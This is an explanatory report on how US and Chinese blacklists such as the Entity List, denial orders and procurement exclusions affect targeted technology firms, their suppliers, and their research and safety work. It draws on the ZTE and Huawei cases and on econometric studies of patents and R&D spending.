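# What government blacklisting does to a technology firm's research and safety work

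## What government blacklists cut off and how their effects are measured

Government blacklisting, or exclusion, is an official act that names a technology firm and bars others from supplying it, buying from it or using its products. Governments usually do this to keep technology away from a foreign military or to keep equipment they distrust out of their country's networks. The United States has mainly blacklisted Chinese companies, and China has responded with its own lists of American ones. Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, is the best-known target. In 2026 the United States also acted against an American company, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

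Anthropic is a frontier AI developer, which means it trains AI models at or near the most capable level of its time. A government that wants leverage over such a company might well blacklist it. This could work, or it could mostly damage the company's safety work and push capability toward its rivals. The outcome depends on how blacklisting affects a firm internally, and most of the evidence on that comes from firms that make products other than frontier AI models.

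### What each instrument forbids, and to whom

Exporters need a licence to send controlled goods and technology to any party on the US Commerce Department's Entity List. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first published the list in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction. According to BIS's *Entity List*, the grounds for listing have since widened to include activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests.

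Officials need little evidence to list a firm. The main regulation, BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, requires "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the firm has taken part in such activities or poses a significant risk of doing so. In November 2026 BIS listed Singapore-based Megaspeed and six other companies over the risk that they would divert advanced chips, without saying that any diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). BIS's *Temporary General License* (2019) explains that a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury adds a firm by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote.

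Anyone supplying the firm with an item covered by US export rules, such as a machine, a program or a technical document, must first get a licence, and BIS withholds nearly all the exceptions available to other exporters. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa note in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (2026) that officials review applications for the vast majority of listed Chinese firms under a "presumption of denial". The regulation does not restrict purchases from a listed firm, so an American may still buy its phones unless another measure forbids it. BIS cannot list an American company, because § 744.11 excludes any "U.S. person".

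A listing alone leaves a gap, because factories in Germany or Taiwan can make much of what American ones make. The foreign direct product rule partly closes this gap by extending export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* covers items that are the "direct product" of specified technology or software, and items from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. For Entity List firms, the rule applies only if the firm's entry has a footnote invoking it. BIS ties footnotes 1 and 4 to broad categories of electronics, computing and telecoms technology, while footnote 5 concerns chipmaking equipment.

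American export controls can also apply to goods made abroad. Two German subsidiaries of the engineering company Bosch made sensors and automotive software in plants that relied on equipment derived from American technology, and Bosch knew that Huawei or its affiliates were the end users. The products therefore needed American licences. Bosch had not obtained them, and in June 2026 BIS imposed a penalty of about $36 million, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

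Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, counted 3 Chinese firms on the list in 1997 and 345 in 2022. In January 2026 Albertson and colleagues counted 3,313 firms from 88 countries, 1,097 of them Chinese, though elsewhere in the paper they find 1,227 with an address in China. The two teams count differently, so the increase from 345 may not all be growth, but much of it is. There were never more than 25 Chinese additions in a year before 2018, but there were 308 in 2024.

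Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, found no additions to the Entity List between October 2025 and 26 June 2026, following a trade truce between the United States and China. The truce also suspended a new rule that would have extended every listing to companies at least half owned by listed firms, an estimated 20,000 more in China alone. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps that rule suspended through 10 January 2027. In November, BIS listed seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

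Denial orders are harsher than the Entity List. BIS issues them either as a penalty for breaking the law or as a protective measure. The standard text, in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 764*, bars the firm from taking any part in a transaction involving controlled items from the United States. It also bars everyone else from supplying such items to the firm, financing their purchase or servicing the ones it already owns, which includes maintenance, repair, modification and testing.

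Procurement exclusions cut off a firm's customers rather than its supplies. The US Defense Department's Section 1260H list names companies that the department considers Chinese military companies, and it restricts American defence contractors from doing business with them. The effects may be broader for biotechnology firms. Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) predicts that those on the list will lose federal contracts, grants and research funding, and that agencies will also have to avoid companies that use their equipment. A supply chain risk designation is a US finding that a vendor's products endanger government systems. It lets an agency exclude those products from its own work and its contractors' covered work, and it can apply to an American company, as it did to Anthropic.

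In June 2026, China's finance ministry also banned government purchases of products made by 46 US defence companies and affiliates, but it exempted US-funded enterprises operating in China (Arnold & Porter, *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies*, 2026).

A government can also close its whole market to a company's product, including private buyers, as the United States did in 2024 with antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. China's "unreliable entity list" is broader. It bars a named company from import and export activities related to China and from new investment there, so the company loses both its Chinese suppliers and its Chinese customers. China put 11 US entities on that list in April 2025. It has since suspended those measures, most recently for two months from 10 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China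 extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026).

US law also treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. BIS's *Deemed exports* excludes permanent residents and naturalized citizens from this rule. According to BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*, the rule comes up mostly in employment. It does not name firms, but once a government places a firm's technology under export control, the rule determines which of the firm's own researchers may see that technology without a licence.

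### Input denial and demand denial

Blacklists can affect a firm's research through input denial, which cuts the firm off from what it buys, or through demand denial, which cuts it off from its customers. The Entity List and denial orders are mainly input denial. Deemed-export limits are too, since they keep technology from the people who would work on it. Procurement exclusions and product bans are demand denial, and China's unreliable entity list is both.

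| What research needs | Route of input denial | Route of demand denial |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Suppliers need a licence for chips and parts | A smaller budget |
| Tools | Sellers withhold design software and laboratory machines; a denial order also stops servicing | A smaller budget |
| Computing power | The firm cannot buy advanced chips, and may be unable to rent them | A smaller budget |
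| Revenue | Products that the firm can no longer build bring in no sales | Customers leave or must leave |
| Staff | Some foreign nationals lose access to the technology | Less money for pay and hiring |
| Outside information | Controlled technical data, and sometimes reports of faults, stop coming in | Fewer users find and report faults |

Demand denial shrinks a firm's budget without directly affecting its laboratory, so a firm with other customers or patient investors can withstand it for some time. Input denial can halt a project even at a firm with plenty of cash. It also eventually reduces revenue, because a phone maker that can't get chips has fewer phones to sell.

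Computing power is the input that matters most for AI, and controls on it have recently expanded. A company that cannot buy advanced chips can rent time on someone else's. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule against doing this through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a licence for advanced computing equipment used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule covers all such companies, whether or not they are blacklisted.

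### Safety capacity

Safety capacity is the staff, money, computing power, information and outside scrutiny that a firm can put into making its products secure and safe. It competes with other research for the same budget, but economists mostly measure research by patent counts and spending, which don't capture safety capacity. If a company moves a hundred engineers from finding security holes in its software to rewriting that software without American components, its safety capacity falls, while its research spending stays the same and its patent count may well rise.

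Safety work also depends on outsiders, who find many of the faults in a product and report them to its maker. A blacklist can hinder this, as US officials recognized when they listed Huawei in May 2019. Four days after the listing took effect, BIS opened a 90-day exemption for a short list of activities. Suppliers could continue to support existing networks and handsets, including with software patches. Researchers could tell Huawei about security vulnerabilities in its equipment, where this served to keep existing networks and phones reliable. Engineers could work with Huawei in the bodies that write 5G standards. The clause on vulnerabilities implies that the listing, though aimed at Huawei's supplies, would otherwise have restricted some of the information that kept other people's phone networks secure.

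The other reason to look at safety capacity separately is that different people bear the loss. Slower research hurts the firm and its shareholders first, while slower security work first hurts the firm's users, who may live in the country that blacklisted it.

### Difference-in-differences and event studies

Nobody can observe what Huawei would have done if it had not been blacklisted, so most of the statistical studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in blacklisted firms with the change in similar firms that were not blacklisted over the same period.

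Here is an invented example. Suppose listed firms averaged 100 patents a year before their listing and 110 after it, while similar unlisted firms went from 90 to 115 over the same years. The estimated effect is

$$(110 - 100) - (115 - 90) = -15.$$

The listed firms patented more than before, but the listing still reduced their output by 15 patents a year, assuming that patenting in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. They check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the listing, which can make the assumption more believable but can't prove it.

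Governments add firms to blacklists in waves. A regression that ignores this will compare firms listed in 2020 with firms listed in 2018 as if the 2018 firms were unaffected. To avoid this, both Cao and colleagues and Albertson and colleagues use a method by the economists Callaway and Sant'Anna that compares each wave only with firms not yet on the list.

An event study of share prices measures something else, namely what investors expect. To continue the invented example, suppose one of the listed firms is worth $10 billion and its shares fall 6% on the day of the announcement. The whole market also fell that day, and from the way these shares usually follow the market, they would have dropped 1% anyway. The remaining 5 points are the "abnormal return", and they amount to $500 million of lost value. The method gives an answer within days. But it covers only firms with traded shares, which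 leaves out Huawei, and it understates the effect if investors saw the listing coming. (Papers on the Entity List also use "event study" for a year-by-year plot of difference-in-differences estimates around the listing date. Share prices do not enter into those.)

### Why the comparison is never clean

Governments select large, inventive, well-connected firms for blacklisting, and few other firms resemble them. Albertson and colleagues found that the average blacklisted Chinese firm had revenue of about 700 million yuan before its listing, compared with 142 million for the average firm that was not blacklisted. Cao and colleagues found that blacklisted firms already filed far more patents than others. The Pentagon now publishes its reasons for putting firms on the 1260H list, which are ties of ownership or affiliation to Chinese state, military or security bodies, according to the law firm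 DLA Piper (2026).

The standard remedy is to match each listed firm with a similar unlisted one, as Cao and colleagues did using sector and patent record. Matching can account for differences recorded in the database, but not for officials' reasons for listing one firm and not the other. If they listed a firm because they correctly expected it to grow faster than its match, the match would have grown more slowly anyway, so the estimate understates the damage.

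Researchers also select firms when they assemble their data. Albertson and colleagues began with 1,227 listed firms but could analyse only 149, partly because they required at least three yearly records after the listing. Their data end in 2024, so this requirement excludes every firm listed in 2023 or 2024. They conclude that listing shrinks Chinese firms but does not, on average, put them out of business. However, the requirement also excludes any firm that collapsed soon after its listing.

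State aid also makes the effects of blacklisting harder to measure. Albertson and colleagues point out that state-backed finance and local subsidies in China may soften or delay the effect of a listing. One study they review found that sanctioned Russian companies imported less but saw their revenue and capital rise, because the government made up the loss with subsidies, contracts and loans. An estimate drawn from such firms measures the combined effect of the blacklisting and the aid. That may be good enough for predicting the next Chinese case, since Beijing would probably step in again, but it is a poor guide to what happens when a firm's own government blacklists it.

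Listings also tend to coincide with wider controls. The China Initiative, a US Justice Department campaign against trade-secret theft and espionage, overlapped with many of the listings that Cao and colleagues studied. They compared firms only within the same sector and year, which removes the effect of any shock that hits a sector evenly, but not of one that hits its leading firms hardest. They also estimate that unlisted firms in the same fields lost some ground, so the measured gap between listed and unlisted firms understates the effect of listing.

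Anyone who studies Megaspeed will face the same difficulty. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power also imposed licence requirements on advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, the three countries where BIS's newly listed companies are based. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the listing was due for publication six days later. If Megaspeed loses its supply of chips in 2027, researchers will not be able to use the data to separate the effect of the listing from the effect of the rule.

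## How suppliers, customers and investors react to a listing

Lawyers at the firm's suppliers are usually the first to act on a blacklisting. They stop shipments while they work out which orders the restrictions cover. In April 2018, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a denial order against ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms network equipment. Reed Smith's *BIS announces denial of export privileges to ZTE and its subsidiaries* (2018) advised ZTE's trading partners to identify every pending or upcoming transaction immediately, including returns, technical support and sales through distributors, and to consult a lawyer before going further.

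Suppliers can apply for licences to sell to a Chinese firm on the Entity List, but the presumption of denial means they will probably be refused, so those with other buyers have little reason to pay for an application.

Within days of a listing, investors drive down the share prices of the firm's American suppliers and drive up those of Chinese companies that might replace them. Banks and insurers take longer to reconsider their exposure. Over the following months, the firm's customers start to wonder whether it can deliver, and some arrange a second supplier. Meanwhile, the firm looks for new suppliers at home or in countries with looser export rules.

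### Why suppliers cut off more than the law requires

Overcompliance means cutting more ties with a blacklisted firm than the law requires, and it can spread to firms that no government has blacklisted. It is often rational, because the penalty for an illegal sale can far exceed the profit on a legal one.

Here is an invented example. A chip supplier would earn $1 million on an order from a Chinese distributor that is not on any list. If the distributor passed the chips to a blacklisted firm and BIS found out, the supplier would pay a penalty of $40 million. Writing $p$ for the probability of that happening, the order is worth taking only if

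$$p \times \$40\text{ million} < \$1\text{ million},$$

which means that $p$ must be below 2.5%. A supplier that can't see what the distributor does with its stock may be unable to rule out a 2.5% chance. It will then refuse an order that would almost certainly have been legal.

Unclear rules make $p$ harder to estimate. In 2018, Reed Smith could not say whether BIS would extend the order to all of ZTE's affiliates, such as its American subsidiary. The suspended rule on companies half owned by blacklisted firms raises the same problem on a larger scale. It adds together all direct and indirect stakes, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025), so a supplier may have to trace ownership through several layers of holding companies. BIS suspended the rule six weeks after issuing it, but only until January 2027. A supplier that signs a one-year contract in December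 2026 can't know whether the rule will restrict sales to its customer by the second month.

Customers can reason the same way. A defence contractor deciding whether to keep using Anthropic's software after a supply chain risk designation would weigh the software's convenience against the risk of losing its government contracts.

The best measurement of overcompliance comes from *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It uses FactSet, a commercial database that records when companies start and stop doing business with each other. The study compares American suppliers whose Chinese customers went onto the Entity List or one of two related BIS lists with American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry whose customers were not listed. It follows both groups from three years before each listing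 to three years after it.

The affected suppliers ended 50–75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not blacklisted. They also formed 38–41% fewer new relationships with Chinese customers. (The paper's text gives this drop as 60–68% because of an error in converting the negative regression coefficients.) These percentages are changes from small starting numbers. Over the whole sample, an affected supplier ended only about one such relationship every two years, so the increase amounts to a fraction of a customer per supplier per year.

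Overcompliance may not explain all of these broken relationships. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared their goods would reach blacklisted firms through intermediaries, since an American exporter may be liable when that happens. They also suggest that a listing works as a "wake-up call" that makes suppliers expect more controls. Some of the Chinese customers may have left first. The data show when a relationship ended but not which side ended it, and a Chinese manufacturer that has just seen a competitor lose its American chips has good reason to look for other suppliers.

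### What American suppliers lose

Crosignani and colleagues also ran an event study on 156 American suppliers, using listings from 2010 to 2022. On average, the suppliers' shares did 2.5% worse than expected in the 20 days after BIS announced that it was blacklisting a customer. That is a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all of them. Giant companies must account for much of the total, because the average loss implies a market value of about $34 billion, while the median supplier had assets of only $1.9 billion. Reactions varied widely, and after a quarter of the announcements the supplier's shares did at least 2.4% better than expected.

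The suppliers' accounts show that investors were broadly right. Revenue fell by 8.6% and employment by 6.6% relative to similar exporters. That fall in revenue is large given that Chinese firms make up only about 9% of these suppliers' customers, though some of those firms presumably place very large orders. Banks cut their term loans to affected suppliers by about 47%, charged more for credit and demanded repayment sooner. They mostly kept credit lines unchanged, so total lending fell by only about 13%.

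The suppliers did not find other buyers either, and their total number of customers fell by about 13%. They gained no significant number of American customers and did not shift toward allied countries such as Japan and South Korea. Three years is a short time to replace a major customer, so some of this business may have come back later.

The way the study selected its main sample probably makes the effects on revenue and employment look somewhat larger. BIS often blacklists a parent company and then adds its subsidiaries in later rounds. The researchers kept a supplier in the main sample only if the first of these rounds was also the one that hurt its share price most, which excluded 17 of the 156 cases. They report similar but noisier results with those cases included.

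A more basic disagreement is whether these losses matter. Marco Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the study, took part in *Back & Forth 5*, a debate run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. His opponent accepts that export controls cost American companies sales, but argues that what matters is their position relative to foreign competitors. On this view, losing a sale to Huawei does little harm unless a foreign company makes the sale instead, in which case it does a lot. The study's evidence suggests that foreign companies did make many of the sales.

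### Who takes over the business

Crosignani and colleagues found that suppliers who had blacklisted Chinese customers and were based in US-allied countries increased revenue by 14–17% relative to similar companies. The effect was much weaker across all non-American suppliers, perhaps because companies in allied countries make the closest substitutes for American technology. For example, Chinese chipmakers bought more machines from the Dutch company ASML for years before the Dutch government restricted those exports too.

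After being blacklisted, firms ended 70–76% more relationships with American suppliers than comparable Chinese firms did, and formed 49–60% more new relationships with Chinese suppliers. Most of their new suppliers were Chinese, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly.

Investors seem to expect this. In *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025) ran an event study of American and Chinese suppliers' share prices. They dated each listing from the first news report, typically 1 to 13 days before the listing took effect, and measured abnormal returns from five days before the report to five days after it. American suppliers lost 2.70% and Chinese suppliers gained 3.48%. In a later poster, with a longer window and 160 American suppliers, Liu and colleagues put the American loss at 2.93%.

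The American half of this result agrees with the New York Fed study, but both teams used FactSet to identify suppliers, so the two studies are less independent than they look. The Chinese half is based on more limited data. Liu and colleagues used a database that lists only each company's five largest suppliers and five largest customers, which leaves out most smaller relationships. They found 126 publicly traded Chinese suppliers, but could confirm for only 74 of them that they were supplying the blacklisted firm before its listing.

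A rise in share prices shows only that investors expected these companies to win business and perhaps to receive government subsidies. In the 2025 draft, the suppliers' return on assets, a measure of profitability, did rise after the listings, but by only about 0.4 percentage points.

It is also unclear whether the replacement suppliers are getting better at making the products they have to replace, because Liu and colleagues report conflicting results. They write in the abstract of their draft that Chinese suppliers increased their research spending and patent filings. But in the results section, they report that the suppliers' patenting fell and their research spending did not change significantly, and they suggest that the suppliers became less inventive because foreign competitors had disappeared. In the later poster, they again report gains, led by state-owned suppliers.

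### What happens to the blacklisted firm

The financial accounts of blacklisted firms show that a listing does considerable damage, which suggests that these firms can't replace their suppliers one for one. Albertson and colleagues used data from 2012 to 2024 to compare 149 blacklisted Chinese firms with similar unlisted ones. The blacklisted firms were publicly traded and private companies that kept reporting after being blacklisted.

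| Measure | Average effect over the five years after listing |
|---|---|
| Revenue | −58% |
| Cash | −51% |
| Cost of goods sold | −44% |
| Total assets | −36% |
| Employees | −33% |
| Profit before tax | No significant change |
| Solvency ratio | No significant change |

Listed firms' revenue was down 35% one year after listing and 82% after five years, while their employment was down 17% and then 64%. The five-year figures come only from firms that BIS listed before 2020, so they may not hold for the much larger group it has listed since.

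The firms ran down their cash first and kept their buildings and machines. They also cut staff more slowly than they lost revenue, which left them with more employees per yuan of sales. Companies behave this way when they hope their trouble is temporary. Electronics and computer companies lost revenue fastest. The computer companies cut jobs roughly in line with sales, while the electronics companies kept more of their workers and their costs rose.

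Albertson and colleagues offer three explanations for why revenue falls so far when the Entity List restricts only what a firm can buy. The firm's products may get worse without American components, so fewer people want them. Customers may take the listing as a warning and move to a safer supplier. Or the firm may have plenty of orders but be unable to fill them. They can't separate these explanations with their data, which matters because a new chip supplier can solve a production problem but can't bring back a customer who now considers the firm a risk.

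That distinction may also reconcile the two sets of results. Crosignani and colleagues counted suppliers, so an American maker of advanced chips and its less capable Chinese replacement count equally. A firm can have as many suppliers as before and still make worse products, or lose customers even though its products are good.

The two studies also cover different firms. FactSet relies on company filings, investor presentations and news reports, so it probably covers large companies better. Liu and colleagues studied blacklisted firms on China's mainland stock exchanges and found no significant change in return on assets and at most a slight fall in staff numbers. Publicly traded companies can raise money from shareholders, and some have close ties to the state. The heavy losses that Albertson and colleagues found may fall mostly on firms with neither advantage.

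### How ZTE came to a halt in 24 days

ZTE had almost no time to replace its suppliers when a US denial order against it took effect. It was China's second-largest maker of telecoms network equipment, according to *One of the World's Biggest Phone Firms Is Stopping Operations* (Meyer, 2018). The order had been suspended since 2017, when ZTE settled charges over illegal exports to Iran and North Korea. BIS activated it after ZTE admitted in early 2018 that it had made false statements to the US government about disciplining the employees involved.

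In March 2018, ZTE argued that it would never have lied on purpose, since the consequence "would effectively destroy the Company", a phrase that BIS quotes in the *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*. The denial order took effect on 15 April and was due to last until March 2025, according to Covington's *Department of Commerce Activates Denial Order Against Chinese Telecommunications Company ZTE* (2018). On 9 May, ZTE announced that its "major operating activities" had ceased. It said in the same statement that it still had sufficient cash, according to Chan's *China's ZTE stops major operations following US export ban* (2018).

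A company with cash, customers and factories stopped operating within weeks because it could not buy American components such as microchips. These components may be a small part of a base station's cost, but a phone network has almost no use for a base station that lacks an essential chip. A firm's vulnerability therefore depends more on whether it needs any part that only one country's suppliers can provide than on the share of its spending that goes to that country.

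ZTE's *2018 Annual Report Summary and Results Announcement* shows the order's effect on revenue, which fell from 27.5 billion yuan in the first quarter to 11.9 billion in the second. The United States lifted the order in July as part of a new settlement, and revenue recovered to 19.3 billion yuan in the third quarter and 26.7 billion in the fourth.

ZTE lost 6.98 billion yuan in 2018, and Li reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the company mainly blamed the $1 billion penalty in the settlement. But the shutdown was expensive too. Without one-off items such as the penalty, ZTE still lost 3.4 billion yuan, compared with a profit of 0.9 billion in 2017. The company returned to profit in early 2019, and ZTE (2019) forecast a first-quarter profit of between 0.8 and 1.2 billion yuan.

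ZTE recovered because its old suppliers came back. The firms that Albertson and colleagues studied could keep operating after they were listed and had time to find substitutes, but BIS rarely removes a firm from the Entity List, and their sales had not recovered after five years.

### What is left for research

ZTE cut its research and development spending by 16% in 2018, the year of the shutdown, from 12.96 billion yuan to 10.91 billion. Its revenue fell by 21%, so research and development spending rose as a share of revenue, from 11.9% to 12.8%. This share, called research intensity, can therefore rise even when a firm spends less on research.

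A longer exclusion puts much more pressure on the budget. Suppose a firm has revenue of 700 million yuan, about the average for blacklisted Chinese firms before their listing, and spends 10% of it, or 70 million, on research. If its revenue ends up 58% lower, at 294 million yuan, the same research budget will take up 24% of revenue, more than most companies can fund from sales.

The firm can use its savings for a while, but the firms in the study held about half as much cash as they otherwise would have. Albertson and colleagues also found no sign that firms borrowed to get through the shock, probably because they had fewer assets to offer as security. The remaining sources of money are shareholders and the state, and a firm that can count on either may keep its laboratories running through years of poor sales. Without their support, it will probably have to cut research once its cash runs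 low.

Even when replacement suppliers deliver on time, engineers still have to test the new parts, redesign products around them and rewrite the software that controls them. The firm can book all of this work as research and development, although much of it only restores what the product could do before the listing.

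## What happens to research spending and patents

Economists disagree about whether the Entity List makes Chinese firms more or less inventive. One team found that blacklisted firms file fewer patents, several others found that they file more, and the main study of research budgets found no clear change. These results are partly compatible. Publicly traded firms probably kept their research spending roughly steady at first, with extra help from the state, and the firms that filed fewer patents were mainly those that had been working with inventors in the United States.

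Cao and colleagues identified 182 blacklisted Chinese firms in a global patent database and compared those that BIS listed between 2013 and 2019 with similar unlisted firms. They estimate that a listing reduced a firm's patent applications by 9.9%. When they weighted patents by how often later patents cited them, the fall was 14.0%. They published these estimates through the World Bank in October 2024 and released a revision of the paper in January 2025 with the same data and headline results.

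Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found the opposite. They compared 30 blacklisted companies on China's mainland stock exchanges with the other non-financial companies there, from 2017 to 2022. They report that blacklisting increased patent applications by 66%, but this understates their own result. Their regression estimates the change in the logarithm of patents, and a change of 0.66 in a logarithm is a rise of

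$$e^{0.66} - 1 \approx 94\%.$$

Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, studied research spending instead of patents. They looked at publicly traded manufacturing and information technology companies from 2015 to 2022, matched each blacklisted company with a similar one, and found no significant change in spending.

| Study | Blacklisted firms | Comparison firms | Measure | Effect |
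|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Public and private firms that patent regularly, listed 2013–2019 | Matched, same sector | Invention patents | −9.9% |
| Cao and colleagues | The same firms | Matched, same sector | Invention patents weighted by citations | −14.0% |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Publicly traded companies, listed 2018–2022 | Matched | Research spending | No significant change |
| Zhang and colleagues | 30 publicly traded companies, 2017–2022 | All other non-financial companies, unmatched | Patent applications of all types | +94% |

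Other teams also found increases. In *Export Controls and Innovation Performance*, Anwar, Hu and colleagues (2024) used matched comparison firms and concluded that blacklisting stimulates innovation. In an early draft, Liu and colleagues report more research spending and more patents at blacklisted companies on the mainland exchanges. A different team, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), found that research spending rose by 49% at Chinese firms affected by a 2007 US rule that restricted certain products rather than named firms.

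### How research intensity rises without more research

Some of the studies that report more research measure research spending as a share of revenue or total assets. These ratios can rise simply because revenue or assets fall, as happened at ZTE in 2018. Huawei's annual reports for 2020 and 2021 show how large this effect can be.

| Huawei | 2020 | 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (billion yuan) | 891.4 | 636.8 | −28.6% |
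| Research spending (billion yuan) | 141.9 | 142.7 | +0.6% |
| Research intensity | 15.9% | 22.4% | +6.5 points |

If Huawei's revenue had stayed at its 2020 level, its 2021 research budget would have been 16.0% of revenue. So almost all of the increase in research spending as a share of revenue came from lost sales. Some of those sales belonged to Honor, a phone brand Huawei sold in November 2020, but selling a business affects the ratio in the same way as losing customers.

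Over a longer period, Huawei did spend more on research. Hayakawa and Yang report that its spending rose from 59.6 billion yuan in 2015 to 101.5 billion in 2018 and 161.5 billion in 2022. It grew by about 19% a year in the three years to 2018, the year before the listing, and by 12% a year in the four years after that. It isn't safe to conclude from the higher total that the blacklisting led Huawei to invest more, or from the slower growth that it held research back. Large budgets tend to grow more slowly than small ones, and there is no equivalent firm that wasn't blacklisted to compare Huawei with.

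The same problem affects averages across many firms. If a firm's assets fell by 36%, the average loss Albertson and colleagues found, it could cut its research spending by a third and still report a slightly higher ratio of research spending to assets.

Hayakawa and Yang suspected that the increases in earlier studies came from firms shrinking, so they estimated the effects on research spending and on assets separately. In the year of the listing, total assets fell by about 6% and research spending did not change significantly. They concluded that the earlier increases may be due solely to falling assets.

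Their reasoning is sound, but their data support it only weakly. A 6% fall in assets raises the ratio by about 6%, too little to explain a large increase. They also found no significant increase in the ratio in their own data. When they repeated the analysis with the Callaway and Sant'Anna method, even the fall in assets disappeared.

Shrinking firms also can't explain every earlier result. Hayakawa and Yang describe a 2024 study by Hu and colleagues, which used data on Chinese companies from 2013 to 2022 and found higher research intensity but little or no effect on the number of patents. In one test, research spending itself rose too. Hayakawa and Yang object that the study did not account for how the US government chooses which firms to blacklist. The objection is fair, because Hayakawa and Yang found that companies with higher labour productivity and larger subsidies were more likely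 to be blacklisted, and such companies might have increased their research spending anyway.

### Research budgets just after a listing

Hayakawa and Yang found no statistically significant change in research spending, but a moderate cut is still plausible. In their matched comparisons, they estimate that blacklisting reduced research spending by 5–6%. Because so few companies were blacklisted, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 15% to a rise of 4%, which makes a large increase unlikely. Their second method gives a wider range, from a fall of 18% to a rise of 20%.

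They also cover only the year of the listing and the year after it. Companies often commit research budgets well in advance, so if blacklisting eventually forces them to cut research, the cuts could easily come in the third or fourth year.

The companies in this study may not have been under much financial pressure yet. Hayakawa and Yang found no significant change in their total income, whereas Albertson and colleagues, who included private firms, found heavy losses of revenue. If the publicly traded companies kept their sales, they could afford to keep funding research, and their steady budgets are poor evidence about research spending at private firms that lost a third of their revenue in a year.

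Hayakawa and Yang estimate that the Chinese government also raised subsidies to blacklisted companies by 25–29% in the year of the listing. The next year's increase was smaller and not statistically significant. Most of the extra money went to companies for which BIS reviews licence applications under a presumption of denial. Some other firms, for which BIS reviews applications case by case, instead increased their inventories by about 15%, probably because they expected stricter rules later. Only 75 of the 411 Chinese organisations that BIS blacklisted from 2018 to 2022 were in this second group.

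The subsidies alone probably could not protect a research budget. The study's summary figures suggest that a typical company in the whole sample spent about 85 million yuan a year on research and received about 16 million yuan in subsidies. A 25% increase in subsidies would add 4 million yuan, or about 5% of the research budget. That could cover the small shortfall that Hayakawa and Yang estimate, but a company that had lost most of its revenue would need far more. Some such companies may get help in other forms, such as cheap loans from state banks or government contracts, which don't appear in the accounts as subsidies.

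### Why the patent counts point in opposite directions

The gap between a fall of 10% and a rise of 94% is too large to be due to chance. It is also unlikely to be due to how the two teams handled firms that joined the list in different years. Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis with two methods designed for this problem and found slightly larger increases. Cao and colleagues checked their result with the Callaway and Sant'Anna method and found a larger fall of about 24%. They describe this as consistent with their main estimate of 9.9%, and it is, given the margin of error. But the difference makes the size of the fall much less certain than its direction.

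The choice of comparison firms probably matters more. Before their listing, the companies Zhang and colleagues studied typically filed more than three times as many patents a year as the comparison companies. They were also younger and had almost twice the assets. The comparison group includes every kind of non-financial company on the mainland exchanges, while the blacklisted companies are concentrated in fields such as chips, software, communications equipment and aerospace. China was investing heavily in several of these fields at the time. If chip companies in general started filing many more patents after 2018, comparing blacklisted chip companies with food and property companies would make the increase look like an effect of the Entity List. Zhang and colleagues adjust for each company's size, age and finances, and for nationwide changes from year to year. They don't adjust for changes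 within an industry, as Cao and colleagues do.

Zhang and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that companies can hardly predict whether they will be blacklisted, but American officials may still have chosen companies that were advancing quickly. A better defence is that they found no significant difference in patent trends between the two groups in the years before the listings. With only 30 blacklisted companies, though, this test can easily miss a difference.

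The two teams also count different types of patent. Cao and colleagues count only invention patents, which are examined most strictly under Chinese law. Zhang and colleagues count all applications in their main analysis, and only about half of these are for inventions. The rest are for lesser types of patent, which are easier to get. They report that invention patents also increased, so the difference in counting may explain some of the difference in size, but not all of it.

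Zhang and colleagues think blacklisting might increase patenting because it exposes firms to more competition and raises the cost of their inputs, both of which push them to innovate. In support, they show that the increase was concentrated in more competitive industries and in companies with high operating costs relative to their assets. The evidence on operating costs is weak, because that ratio also rises when a company's assets shrink.

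### Firms that had invented with Americans

Cao and colleagues divided the blacklisted firms by whether they had ever filed a patent with an inventor based in the United States. After the listing, patent applications fell by about 19% among firms that had and rose by about 56% among firms that had not.

The rise is less impressive than it looks because firms that would otherwise have filed nothing in a given year strongly influence the estimate. Cao and colleagues add one to each firm's patent count and then take the logarithm, so going from no patents to one counts as much as going from 99 to 199. When they looked only at years in which firms filed at least one patent, the rise among firms without American co-inventors was no longer significant, while the fall among firms with them was still about 16%.

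Still, because of this split, two competent studies could disagree even about the direction of the effect. On the first pair of estimates, the average effect would be zero in a sample where 68% of the blacklisted firms had worked with American inventors, negative above that share and positive below it. A study of 30 technology companies on the mainland exchanges could differ from a study of all patenting firms for this reason alone.

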